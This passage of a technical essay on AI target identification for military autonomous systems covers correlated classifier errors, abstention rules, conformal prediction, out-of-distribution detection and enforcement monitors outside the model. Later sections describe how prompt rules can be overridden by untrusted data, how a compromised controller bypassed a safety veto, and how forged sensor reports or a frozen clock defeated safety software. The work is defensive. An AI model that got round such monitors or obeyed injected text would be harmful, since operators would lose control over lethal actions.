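Errors are unlikely to be independent if one model labels all twenty contacts. Suppose one plan in 25 is made in haze, where each label has an 80% chance of being wrong, and that chance is about 1.9% in the other plans. The average error rate is still 5%, or one expected error per plan, but most of the errors fall in the few plans made in haze.

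| | Independent errors | Shared model confused by haze |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one error | 64% | 34% |
| Chance of ten or more errors | about 1 in 90 million | about 1 in 25 |

The chance of at least one error has fallen, so a planner that reported only that chance would make the shared model look safer. The owner should also ask how many labels would be wrong at once in the worst tested conditions, and limit the size of the plan accordingly.

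A second model can check the first, but it may make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation *ρ* between their errors:

chance both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models are wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.3, the figure is about 2.5%. It can reach 5% if the more accurate model is wrong only when the other is too.

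Buying the second model from another company doesn't guarantee independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they had different developers and designs. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models by reading their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but 8.9% of false claims were still accepted by both models, against 9.8% for pairs from one family. With another way of reading the models, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

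Some models do make mostly different errors. *FailBench* (2026) compared 13 systems that judge whether a robot has completed its task. In an average pair, both systems were wrong on only 28% of the cases that either got wrong. For one pair the figure was 82%, because both systems answered "failure" almost regardless of the input. None of these studies tested military sensors, so their percentages don't carry over, but the wide variation is a reason to measure shared errors for the particular pair in use.

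### A 2026 simulation of allocation under sensing uncertainty

Published allocation studies may account for some kinds of doubt but not others. Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, simulated six drones defending a site against ten slower attackers. A central program ranked only attackers whose modelled chance of detection was at least 10%. It scored them on urgency, place in the group and predicted risk of reaching the site, and multiplied each score by a factor for how reliable the drone's estimated state was.

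The defenders intercepted 99.9% of the attackers over 5,000 runs with ideal sensing, and 85.6% over another 5,000 runs with imperfect sensing. In a separate set of 100 runs with slightly different settings, only 23 ended with no attacker reaching the site. This is consistent with the 85.6% rate, because if each of ten attackers had an independent 85.6% chance of being stopped, all ten would be stopped in about 21% of runs.

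The more elaborate treatment of uncertainty made little measurable difference. The full method uses the attackers' uncertain positions to estimate which of them are linked. When Pandey and Muniraj replaced this estimate with a simple one based on distance, 25 runs in 100 had no breach. Raising the detection requirement from 10% to 35% gave 27 runs without a breach. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance, but the stricter requirement did not obviously reduce protection.

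Every contact in the simulation is an attacker, with no birds, hobby drones or friendly aircraft, so the 99.9% figure doesn't measure how often the program would assign a defender to something harmless. The reliability factor describes the estimate of an attacker's state, not of its identity. Because this factor multiplies the score, an urgent contact can still rank above a more reliable one. For example, a contact with a reliability of 0.3 and an urgency of 0.9 scores 0.27, while one with a reliability of 1 and an urgency of 0.2 scores 0.2.

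To test the safeguards in this section, researchers would have to add harmless contacts, give every contact an imperfect identification probability, and count wrongful assignments as well as breaches. They could then show how much each minimum probability reduces protection. The owner needs that figure, and this study can't provide it.

### When the plan stops responding to doubt

A planner has failed if its output stays the same when the doubt in its input changes. A tester can check this by replaying a stored case and changing only one contact's identification probability, for example from 99% to 95%, 80% and 60%. The expected number of errors should rise at every step, and the contact should move to "look again" once its probability falls below the minimum. If the plan is identical at 99% and 60%, some program has discarded the probability.

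Language models used as planners may fail this check even when they state their uncertainty. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models from 2025 how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, and let them decline to answer. The models hardly changed how often they declined as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100 points. When a simple rule outside the model decided whether to answer, using the penalty and the model's stated confidence, all ten scored better on the hardest questions, though none scored above zero. The minimum probability should therefore be enforced in ordinary code that the model can't bypass.

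The failure may also start earlier, in the model that reads the image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) tested six models that answer questions about images by blurring the part of each picture that the question was about. Between 40% and 97% of the outputs barely changed. For a sample of these pictures, a simple classifier could usually detect the blur from the model's own image data, but the model's answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. An unchanged answer isn't always wrong, and on one set of questions the unresponsive cases contained fewer errors. But a confidence figure that stays at 99% after someone blurs the contact doesn't measure what the image shows.

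A plan can also change when no new evidence justifies it. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked language models to predict market movements that were close to coin flips. With no data panel, the models committed to a prediction 24.5% of the time. A panel of real market data raised this to 37.6%, and an invented panel raised it to 36.8%. In related tests, the models' stated probabilities barely changed. A tester should therefore also replay the case with an extra chart or panel that contains no new evidence about the contact, and check that the plan stays the same.

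## Deciding when the system must abstain

A system abstains when it refuses to give an identification or recommendation because the evidence does not meet a set standard. If a planner abstains on every contact below 90% probability, the choice of 90% over 99% needs to be justified. The planner must also abstain on some contacts with a high stated probability, because they are unlike anything in the classifier's training data or because the data behind the figure are out of date. There are five main grounds for abstention, and each calls for a different next step.

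| Ground | Example of a test | Most useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| Low identification probability | The chance of error is above the owner's limit | Look again from another angle or with another sensor |
| Unfamiliar input | The image is unlike the training data | Use a different kind of sensor, or ask someone who knows the object |
| Conflicting sources | Sensors disagree more often than tests predict | Check for a faulty sensor or two separate objects |
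| Stale or missing data | An observation is too old or has no date | Make a new observation |
| Lost communication | The machine cannot reach the approver or the main database | Hold, then return to a safe state |

Any one of the five grounds should be enough for the system to abstain. If the software averaged them into one score, an identification probability of 99.9% could outweigh a blank date.

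### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives the classic rule for setting the limit. The system should abstain whenever the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from abstaining. If a wrong identification is 100 times as bad as an abstention, the two losses are equal at a 1% chance of error, so the system should answer only when the chance of error is below 1%. For the contact with an 80% chance of being an A, answering "A" has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, compared with 1 for abstaining.

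Some mistakes are worse than others. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) sets out the general version of the rule, in which the software multiplies the probability of each possible mistake by its penalty and adds up the results. Suppose a contact is 99.2% likely to be an A, 0.5% likely to be a forbidden B and 0.3% likely to be something else. If every mistake has a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is 0.8 and the system proceeds. If mistaking a B for an A has a penalty of 1,000 instead, the expected penalty is 5.3 and the system abstains.

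*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the limit a contact falls. Probabilities of 99.2% and 99.9% lead to the same decision, so testers can concentrate on cases near 99%. They still need many cases, because it takes about 300 correct results in a row to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

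If the probabilities are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate limit for each label. Suppose that when a classifier assigns a label a 99% probability, its "A" labels are right 99.5% of the time but its "C" labels only 95%. A single limit of 99% would accept "C" labels with five times the permitted error, so "C" needs a higher limit.

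The figure of 100 is the harder problem, because nobody has a common unit for a minute's delay and a destroyed school. Franc and colleagues describe two ways to avoid setting such a figure. The owner can cap the error rate among the answers and let the system answer as many cases as possible, or fix the share of cases it must answer and minimise the errors. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, in which the system ranks cases by expected error and answers them up to a cut-off.

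A cap on the average error rate can accept contacts that Chow's rule would reject. Suppose 90 contacts each have a 0.5% chance of error and 10 each have a 5% chance. The average is 0.95%, so a 1% cap on the average accepts all 100. Chow's rule, with an error counted as 100 times worse than an abstention, rejects the ten. For identifying contacts, the owner should cap the chance of error for each contact rather than the average. Fixing the share of contacts the system must identify is the worst choice, because the system would have to keep answering in thick haze to meet its quota.

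### How many cases the system can answer

In selective prediction, a model answers only when it is confident enough. To evaluate this, engineers rank test cases by confidence and plot the error rate against the share of cases answered. The table gives both figures for the made-up test of 1,000 contacts from the discussion of calibration.

| Contacts answered | Correct | Error rate | Error rate with a perfect ranking |
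|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 735 | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| 800 most confident | 631 | 21.1% | 8.1% |
| 500 most confident | 430 | 14.0% | 0% |

A perfect confidence ranking would put all 735 correct answers ahead of the incorrect ones. This classifier's ranking is far from perfect, and even its most confident group of answers is wrong 14% of the time. Under a 1% error limit, it should abstain on everything unless further tests find a smaller group that meets the limit.

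Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the gap between the last two columns. Blurred data, a weak model and a poor ranking all widen it. Better calibration does little to narrow it, because correcting "95%" to "86%" leaves the same 500 contacts ranked highest. In their tests on photographs, calibrating with temperature scaling made the percentages more accurate but hardly changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained models narrowed it most, since the average can move a doubtful case down the ranking.

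Calibration is still necessary, because without it a 1% limit can't be relied on to hold in practice. But if a system abstains too often, its owner needs a better ranking, which recalibrating the old model won't provide.

The ranking also gets worse when conditions change. Rabanser and Papernot tested models on damaged photographs and on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the damage increased, the gap widened, and abstaining no longer separated easy cases from hard ones.

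### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from test data and has a mathematical guarantee. Engineers hold back, say, 99 labelled contacts from training. They give each one a strangeness score, for example 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label. For a 5% error rate, they take the 95th smallest score as the threshold.

Suppose that score is 0.85. The system then gives a new contact every label with a probability of at least 15%. The contact with an 80% chance of being an A and a 16% chance of being a B gets both labels, so the system abstains. A contact that is 97% likely to be an A gets only the label A.

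If the new contact comes from the same conditions as the other 99, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 5% chance of being among the five highest, so the list of labels omits the true one at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call the share of lists that contain the true label "coverage". This guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce longer lists.

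*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an abstention rule for two labels, which accepts a result only if the list contains exactly one label. If the list contains both, the system can't tell which one applies. If it is empty, the contact resembles neither, which can happen if the score measures, say, the distance to the nearest known example. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls these cases ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. They roughly match the blurred image and the unfamiliar object described earlier.

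It is easy to read too much into the 5%. Suppose the labels are "A" and "not A", and the system produces 1,000 lists. If 750 contain both labels, those lists are always correct, so all 50 permitted errors fall among the 250 single labels. The single labels, which are the only ones anyone acts on, are then wrong 20% of the time. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give the general formula:

error rate of single labels = (permitted error rate − share of empty lists) ÷ share of single labels

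A buyer should therefore ask for this figure and not just the coverage.

*ConRad* (2026), a paper on medical images, makes clear that the guarantee is also an average. It can therefore hide poor results in towns, just as overall calibration can. Engineers can calculate a separate threshold for towns if they have enough held-back examples from towns.

*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that two versions of the method consistently reached their coverage targets of 80% and 90% on aerial photographs. With the model the paper recommends, the lists typically contained two or three labels, so a system that accepts only lists with a single label would often abstain on such pictures.

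#### Why the guarantee fails in the field

The argument about the 100 places works only if field contacts resemble the held-back ones. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for kidney disease on patients from a different dataset. Coverage fell from 97% to 22%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models gave a single label to at least 99% of these patients, and that label was wrong for about three quarters of them. A rule to abstain unless the model gives a single label would almost never have triggered.

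A test can detect that conditions have changed without showing how much the change has harmed a system's predictions. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks into the COVID-19 pandemic and found losses of coverage ranging from less than 1% to more than 70%. Standard tests detected a change in all eight tasks, but their results barely correlated with the size of the loss.

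*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) shows that the guarantee may also fail if someone changes the model's configuration after calibration, and gives an artificial example in which coverage drops to zero. Engineers should recalculate the threshold after every update, and the system should abstain if the model version doesn't match the one they calibrated.

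*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) adjusts the threshold using unlabelled data from the new conditions. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, the adjustment recovered some of the lost coverage but produced longer lists, which would lead to more abstentions.

The kidney study suggests using coverage as an alarm. Measuring coverage requires true labels, and in a war nobody may ever find out what a distant contact was, so the owner can use friendly vehicles with known positions instead. If the target is 95% and the list contains the true label for only 30 of 40 such vehicles, the threshold no longer works there and the system should refer its identifications to people. A good result is less conclusive than a bad one, because friendly vehicles may be easier to recognise than anything else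 in the area.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data engineers used to train and test the model. One common detector compares the model's internal representation of a new image with those of familiar images. If even the nearest familiar representation is too far away, the detector flags the new image as unfamiliar.

The closest public test to the military case comes from US Navy and Air Force laboratories. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues trained classifiers on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types, with heavy noise added (*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, 2025). They set the detector to flag 1% of familiar images. The ranges below cover the four classifiers they examined in detail.

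| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle (114 images) | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects, and random noise | 100% | No correct label exists |

The detector caught everything unrelated to the task but was much worse at finding the vehicle images that the classifier would get wrong. With the most accurate classifier, it flagged 432 of the 1,345 real images from similar angles. Abstaining on these would have avoided 96 mistakes and withheld 336 correct labels. The error rate on the remaining images would have been 8.3%, down from 12.8% but still far above a 1% limit. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector is not a good proxy for the classifier's performance. They tested one main method on small images,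 so a better detector may exist, but a supplier would have to demonstrate it on the buyer's sensors.

A classifier can also rely on the background instead of the object. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) used radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. One network scored 96.8% on scenes like those in its training data and 22.8% on new ones. Hiding the background raised its score on new scenes to 30.8%, so the network had partly learned to recognize the background.

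Shaya then removed the training images of ten vehicle types at one viewing angle and kept those of the other thirty. When the nearest training angle for the missing types was 45° away, the network, which had no "unknown" option, labeled 89.5% of their images as one of the other thirty types. It identified those thirty correctly 69% of the time, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a gap. It identified the missing types correctly only 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had training images at that angle.

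Shaya's remedy can use the existing model. The system has the angle of each image, so it can compare that angle with the nearest one in the library for each candidate type and refer the case to an analyst if the gap is large. In a related test, average accuracy was 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. The same kind of check works for range, weather and sensor settings. The angle check can't recognise a new type of object at a familiar angle, so the system also needs a detector for new types.

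#### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, 10,000 inputs give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. Most are false because familiar inputs outnumber unfamiliar ones 99 to 1. Five unfamiliar inputs still raise no alarm. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, as might happen on a new front, 68% of alarms are correct, but 50 unfamiliar inputs raise no alarm.

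An operator who learns that 84% of alarms are false may start to ignore them, which would be a mistake under Chow's rule. If the classifier mislabels 80% of unfamiliar objects, a flagged contact has about a 13% chance of a wrong label from this cause alone, well above the 1% limit. The system should therefore abstain on all 590 flagged contacts, even though most of them are familiar.

### What happens after an abstention

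When the system abstains, it needs a defined next step, or the contact may disappear from the screen. The system can hold, gather more evidence, refer the case to a person, or return to a safe state, which is a condition chosen in advance in which the machine can wait without causing harm. For a ground vehicle this may mean stopping, but a drone must land before its battery runs out.

| Response | Without a radio link | Main weakness |
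|---|---|---|
| Hold | Possible | The contact may move, and a hovering drone uses up its battery |
| Gather more evidence | Possible with the machine's own sensors | The same sensor may repeat the same mistake |
| Refer to a person | Impossible until the link returns | Cases pile up |
| Return to a safe state | Possible if the machine can navigate by itself | Nobody is watching the contact any more |

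Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) hold in *Software-Defined Defence*, a paper from the German research institute fortiss, that autonomous systems must be able to abort a mission by themselves when communications fail. Losing a link should only reduce what a machine may do. If a weapon under Directive 3000.09 reaches the limit of its intended time or area without a link, it can't get further input, so it has to stop.

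An approval given before the link failed can remain valid for a while, but it should expire with the evidence behind it. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, simulated expiring evidence with two drones and a ground vehicle guarding a stretch of coast. Each confirmed identification was valid for ten seconds unless the sensors renewed it. When the supervisor's approval came within ten seconds of the first confirmation, the software released a mission in every run. When it came after 20 seconds, the identification had expired and the software released no missions.

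The expiry time therefore also limits how long a person has to think. A longer limit would allow more thought but let older evidence through, so it is better to keep a sensor on the contact and renew the evidence. Borghoff and colleagues also point out a flaw in their simulation. The software dated each confirmed identification from when it was produced, so camera evidence that was already two seconds old remained valid for another ten seconds. The clock should start at the time of the oldest observation that the identification needs.

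In three other tests, the sources conflicted, the camera evidence arrived too late, or the supervisor refused approval. The software released no mission in any of the 60 runs. With 20 runs per test, the true failure rate for any one test could still be as high as 16%.

Holding position isn't always safe. In an early version of the simulation, two drones went to the same object and collided. The safety software then ordered a hold, but holding position could not right a capsized drone. So a machine needs a second safe state for when it can't maintain the first.

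#### When one machine's abstention binds the others

Suppose a drone that abstains on an image passes it to four others, and the swarm acts on the first acceptance. If each of the five models independently has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the image, there is a 23% chance that at least one will. One drone's abstention therefore doesn't stop the swarm from acting if a more permissive model accepts the image.

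To prevent this, a drone that abstains should send the others the contact's number, its reason for abstaining and the origin tags of the evidence it used. Any machine whose evidence on that contact comes only from those tagged observations must also abstain. A machine with an independent observation can recalculate, but it must include the abstaining drone's evidence, including any report that disagreed. If the new result meets every limit, the hold ends.

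The new evidence needed to end an abstention depends on why the system abstained. If an image was blurred, a second one from another angle may be enough. If the object is unfamiliar, another image read by the same model shouldn't end the abstention, because the model still can't recognize the object. If the evidence is too old, the system needs a new observation. When one machine abstains because of its own problem, such as a lost link, the others should not have to abstain too, since that problem is not evidence about the contact.

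The hold should last as long as any machine uses the disputed evidence. It must not expire on a timer, because waiting alone doesn't identify anything. A machine that never receives the hold message could still proceed, so checks across the whole swarm have to allow for missing data.

### When an enemy provokes abstention

An opponent who knows the abstention rules can try to trigger them. Jamming cuts links, netting makes a lorry look unfamiliar, and one false report creates a conflict. Borghoff and colleagues demonstrated a subtler attack by stopping the clock of a vehicle's safety software at zero. The software could no longer check whether its sensor readings were fresh, so it blocked every command, and a healthy vehicle stayed grounded in all ten runs. When they froze the clock at a plausible time, the software failed in the opposite way and did not detect that sensors had stopped reporting.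 A timer on the safety board that no other program can alter would prevent both failures.

Removing the abstention rule wouldn't defeat these tricks, because a system that can't identify a lorry under netting would then have to guess. An enemy could exploit the guessing too, by making a protected building look like a military one. If a wrong identification is 100 times as bad as an abstention, the enemy has to provoke 100 needless abstentions to do as much damage as one wrong identification. That comparison is less reassuring if netting is cheap, or if the enemy needs only one abstention at the right moment.

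Binding abstentions make the problem worse, since one captured drone could put a whole swarm on hold. Machines should authenticate each other's messages, and a sudden rise in abstentions from one machine or area should be reported to a person. Abstention also doesn't protect against forged reports that agree with each other. When Borghoff and colleagues fed matching false reports from radar, radio and camera into the simulation, the software confirmed a nonexistent threat in every run, and only the supervisor's refusal stopped the mission.

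An exercise could measure how serious the problem is. An opposing team with a fixed budget would try to cause both holds and wrong identifications, and testers would replay the same recordings with and without each ground for abstention. If the team can cheaply use one ground to cause hours of holds, and that ground prevents hardly any wrong identifications, the owner should redesign it.

### When delay costs lives

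Sofia and colleagues argue that in defence a system should often continue in a degraded state instead of halting, because inaction can be a mission failure. They want systems to be able to adjust the acceptable risk during operation. The law of war also allows decisions under uncertainty. As Trumbull writes in the Lieber Institute article, it requires reasonable, good-faith judgements based on the information available.

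Chow's rule can account for this. Suppose holding carries a penalty of 10 if the contact is a real threat and none if it isn't, while a wrong identification still carries a penalty of 100. The expected penalties are equal when the contact is about 91% likely to be a threat, so urgency lowers the minimum probability for proceeding from 99% to 91%. The contact at 80% stays on hold because holding has an expected penalty of 8 and proceeding has one of 20.

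The owner should set any such emergency limit in advance, and a named person should decide when it applies. If the software could relax the limit by itself, an enemy could create urgency to trigger the change, instead of provoking abstention. Lowering the minimum for an A should not relax the separate limit on a forbidden B.

People can reduce much of the danger from delay without knowing what an approaching object is. They can take cover, move away or warn others, and the system should keep tracking the object and alert them at once. This helps less when those at risk cannot move, such as hospital patients, and in those cases the objection is still serious.

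To determine how much harm delay causes, investigators would need a record of every hold, including its length, what the contact turned out to be and whether anyone came to harm in the meantime. They would also need to know how many of the withheld labels were wrong. Exercises can supply both because the organisers know what every contact is. Wartime records will usually be incomplete, and the contacts that nobody identified are likely to be the difficult ones.

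### When people switch the safeguard off

People may bypass or disable a system that abstains too often. At Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings because they were in a hurry. Results from Rainey and colleagues suggest how often a system might abstain. A detector set to flag 1% of familiar images flagged up to a third of the real images taken from similar angles, and the classifier had labelled most of those correctly. The study involved no operators, so it can't show how people would respond to that many flags.

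The workload alone would create pressure to switch the abstention rule off. If each of the 590 alarms takes an analyst two minutes, every 10,000 inputs produce nearly 20 hours of work. A second automatic check can reduce this if the system abstains only when both checks raise an alarm. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, about 115 alarms remain, which take just under four hours to review, and 78% of them are right. But about 10 unfamiliar inputs now pass instead of 5, and more will pass if the two checks tend to miss the same inputs. The owner has to decide whether a rule that people are more likely to leave on is worth the extra misses.

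It also helps to prevent operators from disabling a whole ground for abstention, while letting them release one contact at a time with a recorded waiver. Before the system enters service, the owner should measure how often it abstains in field conditions and budget for enough analysts and sensors to re-examine those contacts.

The owner can then use the records of released contacts to check whether the abstentions were justified. If the labels that operators forced through are correct as often as those the system gave on its own, the limit is too strict and the owner should relax it openly. If they are wrong much more often, the abstentions were justified, and the operators need more time or help to deal with them.

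## Enforcing prohibited conditions outside the model

Recorded waivers restrain the people who use a system, but the model inside it can also break a rule. A prohibited condition is a situation, defined in advance by people, in which the system must not recommend or act. Examples are a contact inside a protected area, an observation more than six days old, or a greater than 5% chance that the contact is a forbidden B. Whether the model can break such a rule depends on where in the system engineers put the rule.

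### Why a learned rule is only a preference

Engineers can train a model to follow a prohibition, state the prohibition in its prompt, or penalize breaches in its scoring. These methods make a breach less likely but not impossible.

Training changes how probable each output is. A trained model that obeys a rule in 99.9% of the cases where it applies would break it about ten times in 10,000 such cases. That rate comes from tests, and unfamiliar inputs may lower it by an unknown amount.

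*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a security study of AI agents, explains that untrusted data can also override a rule in the prompt, however carefully the rule is worded, because the model receives the rule in the same input as the data it should control. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a military design that relies on rules supplied as text. One language model looks up the rules of engagement for a checkpoint, and a second judges the result. One rule is that "unknown vehicles or persons must be identified before escalation". This prohibition is sensible, but its enforcement depends on how the two models interpret the text.

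Penalizing a prohibited condition does not reliably prevent it either, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, just as a high priority can outweigh a planner's penalty for uncertainty.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes prompting and tuning as ways to "encourage" compliance, and adds a separate check on every action. Prompting and tuning are still useful, because a model that rarely proposes forbidden actions causes fewer blocks and less work for reviewers.

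### What makes a monitor a barrier

The alternative is to let the model propose actions but allow only an enforcement monitor to release them. Computer security has used this arrangement, called a reference monitor, since the 1970s. The monitor is a barrier only if four conditions hold: every action has to pass through it, it refuses any action that no rule permits, people can verify all of it, and no learned component can write to its rules or inputs.

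A simulation by Borghoff and colleagues shows why the monitor's position matters. Each vehicle had a safety board that judged every command, but at first the vehicle's own control program had to apply the board's veto. When the researchers replaced that program with a compromised one, a drone hit a building in all ten runs. They then put a separate gate between the program and the autopilot, which forwarded only approved commands, and the drone stopped in time in all ten runs. The board and its limits were the same in both tests. (After ten runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 28%.)

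For advisory software, showing a recommendation or sending it to another program counts as an action. The gate should therefore sit in front of every screen and every outgoing connection, including old interfaces that are often left off the list. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that watches every channel in both directions, because it must also track where incoming data came from.

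*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) defines a monitor that denies by default as one that refuses any request that matches no rule. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule engine for AI coding agents that, in its main example, allows an action that matches no rule. That may suit coding, where most actions are harmless, but it would be dangerous in a kill web. If a new version of the classifier added a label "C" that the rules don't mention, a monitor that allows by default would pass every C, while one that denies by default would hold them all until someone wrote a rule.

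People can verify a monitor completely only if it is small. Ten checks with three possible results each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and a test program can try them all. Forty checks give about 10¹⁹ combinations, too many to try, so owners should resist adding special cases. A classifier that reads a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs.

Sistla and colleagues also prove general properties of their rules, such as that the order of the rules never changes the verdict, using Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. In two sets of coding tasks, their monitor blocked every attack whose actions it could fully trace. It wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. The proofs cover the rules but not the program that translates a computer's activity into the terms the rules use. A kill web has a similar gap, because proofs about its rules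 would not cover the step from sensor data to a label such as "school".

Access rights can stop learned components from changing the monitor's rules, but it is harder to stop them from influencing its inputs. The monitor can take the time from its own clock and protected areas from a human-approved map, but a contact's identity usually comes from a classifier. The safest way to use a learned output is to let it add a hold but never remove one. The monitor then holds a contact that has a 6% chance of being a B, but a 0% chance doesn't lift a hold caused by the map or the clock.

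A language model that reviews proposals should likewise be able to hold an action but not release one. It may catch something the rules miss, but as *Ring-0 by Default* points out, it still reads text that the proposing agent controls.

### Satisfied, violated or unknown

Each check a monitor runs should have three possible results: the rule is satisfied, the rule is violated, or the answer is unknown. With only the first two, the monitor would have to return one of them even when the data are too incomplete or imprecise to determine which is correct. Suppose a rule forbids action against anything within 500 metres of a protected site, and a contact is measured at 600 metres from the site, with a possible error of 150 metres either way. The true distance is between 450 and 750 metres, so a three-valued check would return "unknown", whereas a yes-or-no check on the best estimate would report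 that the rule is satisfied.

The monitor refuses the action if any rule is violated and releases it only if every rule is satisfied. Otherwise, it holds the action and requests the missing data. Operators need to know whether the monitor has refused or held an action, because a better measurement may settle an unknown distance, but repeating a measurement that clearly shows a violation mainly increases the chance that an erroneous reading will release the action.

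*Kairos* lets its monitor defer a decision for a similar reason, since a monitor that can only approve or refuse must err towards either refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through. The monitor also notifies the agent of every refusal. In a kill web, a planner that was not notified of a refusal might treat the contact as dealt with and stop watching it.

### Signing the rules and checking them again

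Officers must be able to change the rules, because protected sites open, close and move. Sofia and colleagues consider it a strength of software-defined defence that the logic enforcing rules of engagement can change without new hardware. But one mistaken or malicious update could then remove a prohibition from a whole fleet.

A digital signature limits who can make such a change. The officers responsible for the rules use a secret key to compute a code from the exact text of the rule set, and the monitor checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone alters a single digit, the check fails. The monitor should refuse any rule set that is unsigned, expired or older than the one it holds. One officer's signature can be enough to add a prohibition, but removing a prohibition should require signatures from two officers. A waiver should also reach the monitor as a signed message, so that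 nobody has to switch the monitor off to apply it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar system for military orders. Officers would approve a mission plan by signing it cryptographically, and each vehicle would check every manoeuvre against the signed rules, with or without a radio link. The paper's example, a fictional search-and-rescue drone, does not test the idea.

A signature proves who approved the rules and that nobody has altered them since, but the rules may still contain errors, such as a map that omits a school. Before signing, officers should run the new rule set on stored cases and examine every case whose result changes. If someone has typed 50 metres instead of 500, for example, the officers will see cases near protected sites change from hold to release.

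#### Separate hardware

The monitor should run on its own hardware, so that a fault in the model's computer can't disable it. Guarded Swarms, a design that Borghoff and colleagues simulated in a November 2026 study, takes this separation furthest. As a last barrier, each vehicle would carry analog circuits, which run no software and can block or limit a command just before it takes effect. Separate circuits would monitor thrust, tilt, distance to obstacles, power and temperature, and any one of them could intervene.

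Borghoff and colleagues did not build these circuits. They modelled the safety board as a program on the same workstation as the rest of the simulation, and left out the thrust limiter, the temperature protection and the physical emergency stop. Their tests support the logic of the design and the position of the gate, but can't show that the barrier would survive an attack on the vehicle's whole computer. In one run that tested the board alone, the board let through 1 of 400 commands it should have stopped. The likely cause was a delay in the messaging software it shared with other programs. Separate hardware should prevent such delays.

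An analog circuit can compare a distance with a limit, but it can't read a map, a date or an approval. Since many prohibitions in a kill web depend on such information, the network also needs a small digital monitor with its own processor, memory and clock. For advisory software, the monitor could be a separate server that the model's vendor can't administer.

#### Rechecking just before the action

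The age limit on observations already requires a final check, and some conditions change much faster than a site's function. If a contact 600 metres from a protected site moves towards it at 10 metres per second, it crosses the 500-metre limit after 10 seconds, so a check from half a minute ago is out of date. *Kairos* points out that an effect on an outside party is irreversible once the system has sent it, so the final check has to come before the system sends it.

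Each release should name the contact, the evidence behind it, the version of the rules and an expiry time. The final check confirms that all of these are still valid and sends its result to the decision record.

A release should also work only once. The two drones in the early Guarded Swarms simulation collided because the software issued another mission whenever the sensors reconfirmed the same object, and the program that assigned the vehicles treated each mission as new. Borghoff and colleagues fixed this by assigning each object only once.

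### Falling back to a simple controller

A monitor that blocks a moving vehicle's command must also give the vehicle something safe to do. Engineers developed the Simplex architecture to test new controllers on dangerous equipment, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety normally runs the system. A simple, trusted controller stands by for dangerous situations. A monitor determines when to switch between them.

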